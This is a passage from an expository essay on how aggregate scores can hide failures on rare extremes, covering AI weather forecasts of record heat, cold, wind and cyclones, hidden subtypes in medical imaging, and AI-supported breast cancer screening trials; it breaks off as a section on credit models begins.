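In their October 2026 reply, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues explain that a test restricted to observed records favours forecasters who predict extremes too often. Someone who forecasts record heat every day will look good on such a test because it ignores the days when no record falls. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

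If x is the forecast, y the outcome and t the old record, the score that Zhang and colleagues relied on is an outcome-weighted squared error:

outcome-weighted error = Σ r (x − y)² / Σ r,

where r is 1 if the outcome broke the record and 0 if it did not. This is the average squared error over the cases that turned out extreme. The forecast that minimises it is E[Y | Y > t], the average of the possible outcomes that would break the record. A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore predict a record every time, even when one is very unlikely.

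A threshold-weighted squared error instead covers all cases, but counts only the part of the forecast and outcome that lies beyond a threshold fixed in advance. For heat, each case contributes

s(x, y) = (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊,

where (z)₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula is easier to read when split into the four possible results:

| Result | Forecast | Outcome | Contribution to the score |
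|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | above t | above t | (x − y)² |
| Miss | at or below t | above t | (y − t)² |
| False alarm | above t | at or below t | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) |
| Correct rejection | at or below t | at or below t | 0 |

Suppose the old record is 40°C. If the forecast is 39°C and the temperature reaches 41°C, the forecast is a miss and adds 1 to the score. If the forecast is 41°C and the temperature reaches only 39°C, the forecast is a false alarm and adds 3. The ordinary squared error is 4 in both cases. A false alarm adds three times as much as a miss whenever the forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold on opposite sides.

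Biegert and colleagues warn against treating this ratio as a measure of real-world consequences. It probably arises because the score is designed to reward forecasts of the conditional mean. If 39°C and 41°C were the only possible outcomes, forecasting 41°C would score better on average than forecasting 39°C only when the chance of a record exceeded 75%. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres would want to act at a much lower probability.

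Biegert and colleagues applied both scores to the same forecasts for 2022, up to ten days ahead. They compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather used in day-to-day forecasting and with Aurora, a newer AI model. As in the earlier results, HRES was generally best on the outcome-weighted score for all three kinds of record. On the threshold-weighted score, Aurora was generally best, and HRES did considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times.

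The reason is visible in the share of records each model missed and the share of its alarms that were false, over all lead times together:

| | Heat: missed / false | Cold: missed / false | Wind: missed / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% / 65% | 49% / 46% | 62% / 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 37% | 91% / 68% |
| Aurora | 73% / 29% | 65% / 22% | 90% / 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% / 50% | 94% / 43% | 96% / 76% |

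For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast about 152, of which 53 were right and 99 were false alarms. Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 were right and 11 were false alarms. Replacing HRES with Aurora would remove 88 false alarms and add 26 misses. For a service that issues a warning whenever the model forecasts a record, HRES is better if missing a heat record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the break-even ratio is about 2. These ratios are modest for deadly hazards, and well below the nine to one implied by the surgical threshold for ovarian tumours.

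A service could instead use a lower threshold and warn whenever Aurora comes within a degree of the record. How well this works depends on how much information the forecasts contain about coming extremes. To measure that, Biegert and colleagues replaced each forecast with a distribution of outcomes, fitted to what had followed higher and lower forecasts by the same model, and scored the distributions. After this correction, HRES no longer had a consistent lead, and Aurora and GraphCast did better on cold records at medium and long lead times. In a separate breakdown of the threshold-weighted score, all the models also had roughly the same amount of information, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Biegert and colleagues fitted and scored the correction on the same data, so these results are an upper limit on what a forecaster could get from each model.

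Zhang and colleagues knew about the forecaster's dilemma and ran two other checks. In one, they shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts and recorded its precision and recall after each shift. HRES had higher precision than the AI models at the same recall. This is stronger evidence than the error on observed records because it counts false alarms and doesn't depend on each model's particular threshold.

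The other check selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping only those in which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had the lower error, although on far fewer cases. Selecting cases this way avoids rewarding exaggerated forecasts, but it discards every case in which only HRES predicted a record. In the 2022 figures, HRES forecast 152 heat records for every 60 from GraphCast, so such a test would exclude at least 60% of HRES's heat-record forecasts.

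### Rankings change with the reference data

Both checks also depend on what counts as the true weather. Thermometers don't cover the globe evenly, so researchers usually score forecasts against a gridded estimate. One such estimate is ERA5, which has a resolution of about 31 km. Another is HRES-fc0, the state of the atmosphere at hour zero of each HRES forecast. It has a resolution of about 9 km and comes from a newer version of the physics-based model. By convention, researchers score AI models trained on ERA5 against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0, so that no model loses points for differences between the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues followed this convention in their main comparison.

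The ERA5 and HRES-fc0 estimates often disagree about extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted 622,799 record-heat cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 cases appeared in both, although many of the others were close together in place and time.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison between HRES and the three AI models for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring every model against both estimates. These are the errors of two-day forecasts, with records chosen from ERA5:

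| | HRES / GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES / GraphCast, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, all cases (°C) | 1.60 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 1.36 |
| Temperature, heat records (°C) | 2.27 / 1.42 | 0.87 / 1.40 |
| Wind, all cases (m/s) | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.59 / 0.69 |
| Wind, wind records (m/s) | 1.35 / 1.59 | 1.16 / 1.51 |

For temperature, each model has the lower error when scored against the data it is most closely related to, both on average and on records. This was also true when Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only the heat records that both models had predicted. GraphCast had the lower error against ERA5 (1.07 versus 1.31), and HRES had the lower error against HRES-fc0 (0.90 versus 1.09). Zhang and colleagues had used HRES-fc0 for their version of this check. Their version differs in that the GraphCast they tested had been adjusted to HRES-fc0, but a lower error against HRES-fc0 alone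 is weak evidence that HRES is better at heat records.

Precision and recall also depend on the reference. The F1 score combines them into one number, where higher is better. For heat records, GraphCast scored 0.47 and HRES 0.29 when both were compared with ERA5, but HRES led by 0.53 to 0.40 when both were compared with HRES-fc0. When each model is scored on its own reference, ERA5 for GraphCast and HRES-fc0 for HRES, HRES leads by 0.53 to 0.47, in line with the original result.

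The convention also favours HRES when records are chosen from ERA5, because they will include many cases where ERA5 itself is slightly too extreme. That excess counts as error for the AI models, which are scored against ERA5, but not for HRES, which is scored against HRES-fc0. In the repeat by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the error of HRES against HRES-fc0 was 0.87°C on heat records chosen from ERA5, lower than its 0.96°C on ordinary days, but 1.16°C on records chosen from HRES-fc0. This can't fully explain HRES's advantage on records, because HRES still did better when Zhang and colleagues chose and scored everything with HRES-fc0. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge, though, that using HRES-fc0 slightly favours HRES.

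The evidence that AI models do worse on records despite better average accuracy is stronger for wind than for heat or cold. Against ERA5, all three AI models had lower average wind errors than HRES but higher errors on observed wind records. HRES kept its advantage on those records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. However, this comparison is still subject to the forecaster's dilemma, because selecting only observed records can favor models that overpredict extremes. On wind records that both models had forecast, the AI models had lower errors than HRES against ERA5, and results against HRES-fc0 were mixed.

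### Why HRES has lower errors on records

Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing HRES with these AI models is unfair. The AI models were trained on squared error and so estimate the conditional mean, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so its forecasts don't shrink towards the average. They think this is why HRES does well on observed records.

The argument is right about the AI models' bias. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that even a perfect forecast of the conditional mean will be too low, on average, for outcomes selected because they were high, and that raising the cut-off can only increase the shortfall. In the normally distributed example used earlier, where the inputs explain 64% of the variance, the average forecast for cases with outcome y is 0.64y. The shortfall is therefore 0.36y, which grows in proportion to y even though nothing caps the forecasts.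 So a bias that grows with the record margin doesn't show that AI models can't forecast values beyond the range of their training data.

However, being a single run cannot by itself explain why HRES has the lower error. Let μ be the conditional mean, and let D be an independent random draw from the correct forecast distribution, which has variance σ². For any outcome y,

E[(D − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ².

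The draw is independent of the outcome, so knowing that the outcome was extreme gives no further information about where the draw fell. The formula holds on record days too, and the draw's expected squared error is still larger than the conditional mean's by the spread σ². On average, the draw also falls short by as much as the conditional mean does. If HRES and an AI model were both perfect and used the same information, HRES would therefore have the higher squared error on the records that happened.

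ECMWF also runs its physics-based model many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Wessel and colleagues also found that when heat records occurred, HRES predicted higher temperatures than the ensemble average in more than 80% of cases. An independent draw from a symmetric distribution would be above the average only about half the time.

Something else must therefore be helping HRES, and there are at least four candidates:

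- **HRES may run too hot.** It forecast 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred in 2022. In the normal example, adding 0.18 standard deviations to every random draw is enough to match the conditional mean's error on outcomes of 3, and makes forecasts above 3 about 1.8 times as common. This could explain much of the result for heat, but not for cold or wind, where HRES forecast about the right number of records.
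- **HRES may have more information.** A small advantage would be enough. In the same example, a random draw matches the conditional mean on outcomes of 3 if its inputs explain 69% of the variance instead of 64%, although its average squared error over all cases is 0.62 against 0.36. This fits best at short lead times, where HRES had its largest advantage on records. One day ahead, Biegert and colleagues found that it was also slightly more accurate than the AI models over all cases.
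- **The AI models may fall short of the true conditional mean.** They could smooth the weather too much or fail on conditions they have never seen, which is the explanation Zhang and colleagues favour.
- **The reference data may share errors with HRES.** If HRES and HRES-fc0 are wrong in the same way, the forecast and the supposed outcome are no longer independent, and the formula above doesn't apply.

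The published comparisons do not separate these explanations. For heat, Wessel and colleagues come closest by comparing ensemble averages, so that the AI and physics-based forecasts both estimate a conditional mean. On observed heat records, the averages of two newer AI ensembles were off by 1.4 to 2.9°C, compared with 2.8 to 4.1°C for the physics-based ensemble. This score leaves out false alarms and uses HRES-fc0 as the reference, but newer AI models evidently don't have to be worse than physics-based ones at estimating how hot a record will be.

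### Forecasts that give probabilities

An ensemble provides probabilities as well as an average. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the old record, the ensemble gives a 20% chance of a new one. The usual score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, then

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. At every temperature z, the score takes the forecast probability of staying at or below z, compares it with what happened and squares the difference. It then adds up these squares over all temperatures. Lower is better. The CRPS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe.

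The threshold-weighted CRPS uses the same formula but adds up only the part above the threshold t:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ from t to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz.

This is the same as replacing every forecast and outcome below t with t itself and then computing the ordinary CRPS. Differences between temperatures below t, such as 25°C and 30°C, no longer affect the score, but false alarms still do.

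Suppose the record is 40°C, the only possible outcomes are 38°C and 41°C, and the true chance of 41°C is 30%. An honest forecaster gives 30% and an exaggerating one gives 60%. Lower scores are better. If the record falls, the honest forecaster scores 0.49 and the exaggerator 0.16, so the exaggerator looks about three times as good on record days. If it doesn't fall, they score 0.09 and 0.36. Over all days, the honest forecaster has the better expected score, at 0.21 compared with the exaggerator's 0.30.

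Wessel and colleagues used this score to evaluate forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. They compared ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen (56 members) and WeatherNext 2 (64 members). Three days ahead, the ordinary CRPS was 17% lower for WeatherGen and 25% lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble. Both were also at least 20% better on the threshold-weighted CRPS for records. The Brier score measures the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and what happened (1 or 0). On that score, WeatherGen was 21% better and WeatherNext 2 was 24% better.

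Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble. For the AI ensembles, the figure was 9% to 21%. In London in July 2022, the temperature was above every physics-based member even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave it a substantial probability.

Much of this difference comes from a known fault in the physics-based ensemble, whose members are too similar and tend to be too cool. Wessel and colleagues corrected it with a standard statistical method that uses past errors to adjust the ensemble's average and spread. Afterwards, only 9% to 16% of records were hotter than every member's forecast, about the same as for the AI ensembles. However, the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and the AI ensembles still had better threshold-weighted scores. Weather services that already make such corrections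 are likely to gain less from switching to AI than the raw comparison suggests.

The choice of reference data also affects the comparison, because WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 were both adjusted to HRES-fc0, the main reference. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, results were inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records three days ahead. They also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, which come closest to an independent reference. There, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records over the physics-based ensemble by 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. The AI ensembles still missed about half the station records, with 50% to 52% above every member, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Their lead was also much smaller at the stations than against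 the gridded HRES-fc0 data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, with forecasts from two to ten days ahead and records going back to 1979. Measured against ERA5, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18% to 34% lower for heat and 34% to 41% lower for cold. By day ten, the advantage had shrunk to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

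Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the AI models' advantage on heat generally grew as the threshold rose further above the old record. It would have shrunk if the models had hit a ceiling. The evidence for the largest margins is limited, because only 28 cases exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes, and some probably belonged to the same heatwaves. The physics-based ensemble also gave such cases about eight times too much probability two days ahead, so some of the AI models' advantage reflects the ensemble's false alarms.

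At the record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat two days ahead came from cases in which no record occurred. For the other three ensembles, between 42% and 46% of the improvement came from actual records. On the records that did occur, WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score was almost the same as that of the physics-based ensemble, and its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse. Fewer false warnings are a benefit, because people stop listening to a service that is often wrong. But a 21% improvement in a score for extremes would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model is better at warning of heat that actually arrives.

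This seems to conflict with the finding that far fewer records exceed the forecasts of every WeatherNext 2 member. The choice of reference may explain some of the difference, since Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 for this breakdown. When they scored everything against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2 did well, but the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble on heat just above the old record.

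Results for wind were mixed. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold, while the fourth, a small version of DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, two of those three, including WeatherNext 2, were about 5% worse on winds far above the old record. An average score can also hide better results on rare cases. Two of the AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on record winds two days ahead, although their ordinary CRPS for wind was about 19% worse.

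The combined evidence is against the prediction that AI ensembles would fail on record heat the way the older models seemed to. For wind, the result depends on the model, the lead time and how extreme the wind is. Both ensemble comparisons cover only 2022, and neither includes rainfall.

### Tropical cyclones and extremes from other regions

Weather that sets a local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole globe. A temperature that would be a record in London can be ordinary in Madrid, and a model may be able to apply what it learned in one place to another. Zhang and colleagues cite the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well, perhaps because the weather resembled past extremes in other regions.

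In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and removed Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from some of the training sets. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the version trained without any of these storms could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker ones. Versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin kept some skill there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. This is unusually clear evidence that an average can hide a loss on extremes, because the researchers caused the loss themselves and the global score barely changed.

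Early AI models were often good at predicting where cyclones would go but underestimated how strong the most intense ones would get. ECMWF's AI model still had this fault. According to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the model's track forecasts were very good in the 2025 season, but its intensity forecasts were worse than assuming typical values for the time and place. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies to the model's single forecast but not its ensemble.

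Google DeepMind added expert records of nearly 5,000 past storms, including their strength, to the global weather data used to train its hurricane model. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that, for storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind structure were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model uses a grid of about 28 km, which specialists had thought too coarse for forecasting intensity. AI models therefore don't have to underestimate storm strength, and the right training data can make a large difference.

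In 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its intensity forecasts only matched the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes how AI ensembles also beat the main physics-based ones on the track of Hurricane Isaias in October. The physics-based ensembles placed the landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

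The season's figures are averages over all storms, and most forecasts are for storms that are not about to strengthen suddenly. The most dangerous cases involve rapid intensification, when a storm becomes much stronger within about a day, sometimes just before landfall. DeepMind cites its success with Hurricane Melissa in 2025, when its model helped forecasters predict both the rapid intensification and the landfall in Jamaica. One storm is not enough to show how often the model would miss such an event or raise a false alarm.

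## Medical images with dangerous subtypes under one label

Weather forecasters can pick out the extreme days afterwards because instruments recorded how hot or windy each day was. Medical test sets often don't record which cases were obvious and which were subtle. A label such as "fracture" or "lung cancer" can cover both, and researchers can't score them separately without that record.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem hidden stratification. One class contains distinct, unlabelled subtypes, so the overall score can hide failure on one of them. The problem starts with coarse labels, often chosen because finer ones would take too much of a specialist's time. The common or easily recognised subtype then dominates training, and because the test set has the same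 labels and a similar mix of cases, it dominates the score too. In medicine the less common subtype is often the dangerous one, since serious disease tends to be rarer than mild disease.

### Collapsed lungs and hip fractures

The best-known example comes from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its label for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, covers both untreated patients and those already treated with a chest drain, a tube commonly inserted for the condition. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, whereas patients with a drain are usually in little danger.

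A radiologist looked through the errors of a network trained on these images and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was visible, and found one in 80% of the collapsed lungs. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. Precision was 90% with a drain and 60% without. The network had apparently learned to use the drain as a shortcut, which is no help with patients whom nobody has diagnosed yet. (The AUCs don't quite fit together. With the same negative cases throughout, the overall figure would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, so they probably come from slightly different sets of cases.)

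Their other main example is a network that detects hip fractures, with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. Even if it had missed every subtle fracture, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 38 subtle fractures, of which the network missed about four. Its true sensitivity on subtle fractures could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%.

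A network can also do worse on a hidden subtype that is neither rare nor dangerous. In MURA, a set of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases. The network's AUC was 0.76 for this subtype and 0.91 overall. The original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal, so the network learned from inconsistent examples. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered this failure unlikely to matter much to patients.

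These results are all performance gaps. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not test an older network or radiologists on the same subtle fractures or untreated lungs, so the results cannot show a tail regression.

### Three ways to find hidden subtypes

The most thorough method is to have specialists list the subtypes that matter and label each test case by subtype, which is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the gap in hip fractures. The much larger training set doesn't need these labels. But specialists can only list subtypes they have thought of, and new treatments or diseases can make the list out of date.

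Error auditing is quicker. A specialist looks for patterns in the network's mistakes, as the radiologist did with chest drains. This can reveal a problem nobody expected, but a very rare subtype may produce too few errors to show a pattern.

The remaining method is clustering. A program groups images that the network represents in similar ways, and people then compare the groups' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It failed on MURA, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. A reviewer could hardly have identified either subtype by comparing these groups.

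Clustering depends on the network representing the subtypes differently, which is least likely when the network can't distinguish a subtle abnormality from normal tissue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also considered only groups of more than 100 images, which would exclude a group made up of the 38 subtle fractures. Newer tools search in other ways. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, for example, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found groups of skin lesions with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.82. These groups only weakly matched patients' sex and age.

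### Foundation models on rare findings

Developers build many newer imaging systems by adapting foundation models to particular tasks. These models first learn from very large collections of images, often paired with text. The review *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) warns that common diseases can crowd out the features needed to recognise rare ones, so that extreme scaling makes models worse at specialised, high-stakes diagnoses. That would be a tail regression, but few studies test for it by comparing old and new models on the same rare cases.

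In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a contest to detect 30 findings in chest X-rays. They ranked entries by average precision, which is high when a model ranks images with a finding above images without it. They calculated it for each finding and then took the mean, so a rare finding counted as much as a common one. These are the results of the top four entries:

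| | All findings | Common | Rare | Very rare | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.585 | 0.734 | 0.468 | 0.826 | 0.608 |
| 2nd | 0.483 | 0.736 | 0.455 | 0.328 | 0.143 |
| 3rd | 0.460 | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.381 | 0.437 |
| 4th | 0.430 | 0.690 | 0.359 | 0.347 | 0.689 |

The top two entries were almost equal on common findings, and nearly all of the winner's lead came from six very rare ones, including collapsed lung. Averaging over images instead of findings would have shown little difference between the two entries. The fourth-place entry, built on a foundation model called Ark+, had the best score for collapsed lung.

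However, the scores for very rare findings are based on only a few images. For hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung), the winner scored 1.000 and the others 0.167 or less. These scores are consistent with a single positive image that the winner ranked first and the Ark+ entry ranked sixth. The contest also compared recent models with each other, not with earlier models or radiologists.

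Dong and colleagues conclude that performance falls as findings become rarer. Part of that fall comes from their metric, average precision, which is lower when there are fewer positives, even for a random ranking. AUC doesn't have this problem, and it is not always lower for rare findings. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76 for common findings in ChestX-ray14 and 0.81 to 0.83 for rare ones. The most frequent finding in that dataset is also the hardest, while many rare ones look distinctive. In another dataset, CheXpert, AUC fell from 0.84 for common findings to 0.78 for rare ones. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* found that nine of ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in a set of teaching cases, although such cases may be clearer than those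 seen in a clinic.

RadLE 2.0 compares general-purpose chatbots with radiologists on 200 difficult radiology cases, asking both for a diagnosis and a confidence level. Confident correct answers earn the most points, confident wrong ones lose the most, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy, so accuracy alone would have hidden much of the difference in confident mistakes, which a doctor or patient is most likely to act on. The cases are hard but not necessarily rare or dangerous, so these results are only indirect evidence about whether models get worse on rare, high-consequence cases. Models are also improving quickly. In September 2025, radiologists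 scored 83% and the best model 30% on the 50 cases of the first version, according to *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

### Groups that models underdiagnose

Other studies divide patients by race, sex or age instead of by disease. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero, a foundation model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports, with three radiologists on the same 666 images. The model did about as well as the radiologists or better on three findings, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But the model's miss rates differed more between groups, such as white men and Black women, than the radiologists' did.

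The larger gap doesn't show that the model missed more disease in Black women than the radiologists did. The samples are also small. About 5% of the images in the full dataset come from Black patients. At the same rate, this test would include about 36 such images, and fewer with any given finding. Yang and colleagues report p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which so few patients could hardly support. Their test may have treated repeated resamplings of the same data as new observations.

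They also compared CheXzero with an older type of network, trained on labelled images. The two had nearly the same AUC for identifying X-rays with no abnormality (0.85 and 0.84). CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on data from the hospital where it was trained, but generally larger ones on four datasets from elsewhere. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) likewise found that better overall performance did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups.

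Some of these gaps may arise because a model tends to give one group lower scores but applies the same threshold to everyone. CheXzero's results fit this pattern, since the groups it underdiagnosed more often were also the ones it overdiagnosed less often. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), a study of 133 models, attributes race and gender differences to this shared threshold. If so, a lower threshold for the underdiagnosed group would reduce misses but increase false alarms. The problem with chest drains is harder to fix, because the lower AUC means that the network is worse at telling untreated collapsed lungs from other X-rays across thresholds in general.

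### Breast screening and the cancers it misses

The evidence from breast screening is much stronger because researchers have followed large numbers of women. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in Germany. Radiologists could choose to use software that tags some mammograms as normal and warns them if they are about to clear a suspicious one. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%.

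The increase was uneven. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and sometimes never would, rose by 67.6%. Detection of invasive cancers of grade 3, the most aggressive grade, fell by 28.7%. If AI caused the fall, it is a tail regression.

The evidence for that is weak but hard to dismiss. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.4% to 48.4%, and this was one of many subgroup results. The AI group had more cancers with no recorded grade (66 against 18), but the unadjusted rates would be equal only if all 66 were grade 3. Radiologists may also have looked less carefully at mammograms once they saw that the software had tagged them as normal, which could explain the fall. Among mammograms that the software classed as normal, radiologists who could see the tag found 20 cancers in 154,891 women, while those who couldn't see it found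 25 in 107,164, nearly twice the rate. However, the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed.

A group with fewer detected grade 3 cancers may have had fewer to find, so detection rates can't show whether screening missed more of them. A better approach is to count interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the mammogram, and others grew quickly afterwards.

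The main outcome of the MASAI trial in Sweden was the rate of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and highlighted suspicious areas. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93).

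MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new procedure is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the trial would succeed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval-cancer rates, with AI support versus without, lay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This is good evidence that AI support did not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, but it does not prove that AI reduced them or rule out a smaller increase. An 18% increase, the upper limit of the interval, would mean about 32 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

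A small trial can't pass this test just by finding "no significant difference", because too little data gives a wide confidence interval that crosses the margin. Proving that AI reduces interval cancers would take a much larger trial. If the true rates matched those observed, it would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

Counting interval cancers is a strong test because finding more slow-growing cancers can't make up for missing aggressive ones, as it can in a detection rate. The women's later diagnoses also reveal cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. A trial also measures what happens when radiologists work with the software, including any tendency to trust it too much. The count excludes false alarms, so a programme could lower it by recalling almost everyone for further tests. This did not happen in MASAI,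 where specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

The trial did not show the pattern seen in Germany either. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 against 48), or of more aggressive biological types (43 against 59). These differences could be due to chance, but they are all the opposite of what a tail regression would produce. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, improving for invasive cancer but not for cancer in situ. The trial is the best evidence in medical imaging that an AI-supported process can find more disease without an unacceptable rise in the rare harm, although it applies to one system and one way of using it.

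### Google's system in the NHS

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system on past scans from 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service screening programme. The AI caught 54.1% of all cancers recorded over 39 months of follow-up, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%).

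The AI also flagged 25.0% of the 336 interval cancers. This figure alone can't show that the AI is better than the existing process, because that process missed every interval cancer by definition, and the AI could not do worse on them. The AI marked the precise site of the cancer in only 58% of the cases it flagged, so some of its successes may have been luck.

A simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader gives a fairer comparison because it counts losses as well as gains. This arrangement found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, 215 of them high-risk, and missed 40 that the human readers had found, 35 of them high-risk. Kelly and colleagues count every invasive cancer as high-risk, so the category could still hide worse results on a rare aggressive type, but the overall balance strongly favours the AI.

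Kelly and colleagues found no systematic differences in performance by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. For two small groups, however, they could not rule out that the AI's sensitivity was more than five percentage points below the first reader's. One group was women of mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers among them. The AI's sensitivity for these women was 4.8 percentage points lower, a difference of one cancer. They estimate that a reliable test would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms. The results are therefore reassuring for large groups but provide little evidence about very small ones.

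Researchers tested the system on new patients at 12 London sites, without letting its results affect anyone's care. In about the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the old scans, so this aggregate metric did not reveal the problem with recall rates.

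One cause was a newer type of mammography machine. In the old data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on it, compared with 6.3% on an older machine from the same manufacturer. The newer machine accounted for only 4% of those scans, so it had little effect on the overall recall rate of 6.5%. Kelly and colleagues raised the thresholds, which reduced recalls to 6.7% and 10.0%. They could see the drop in recalls within weeks, but it would take years of follow-up to learn whether the AI missed more interval cancers at the higher thresholds.

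## Credit models, thin files and downturns

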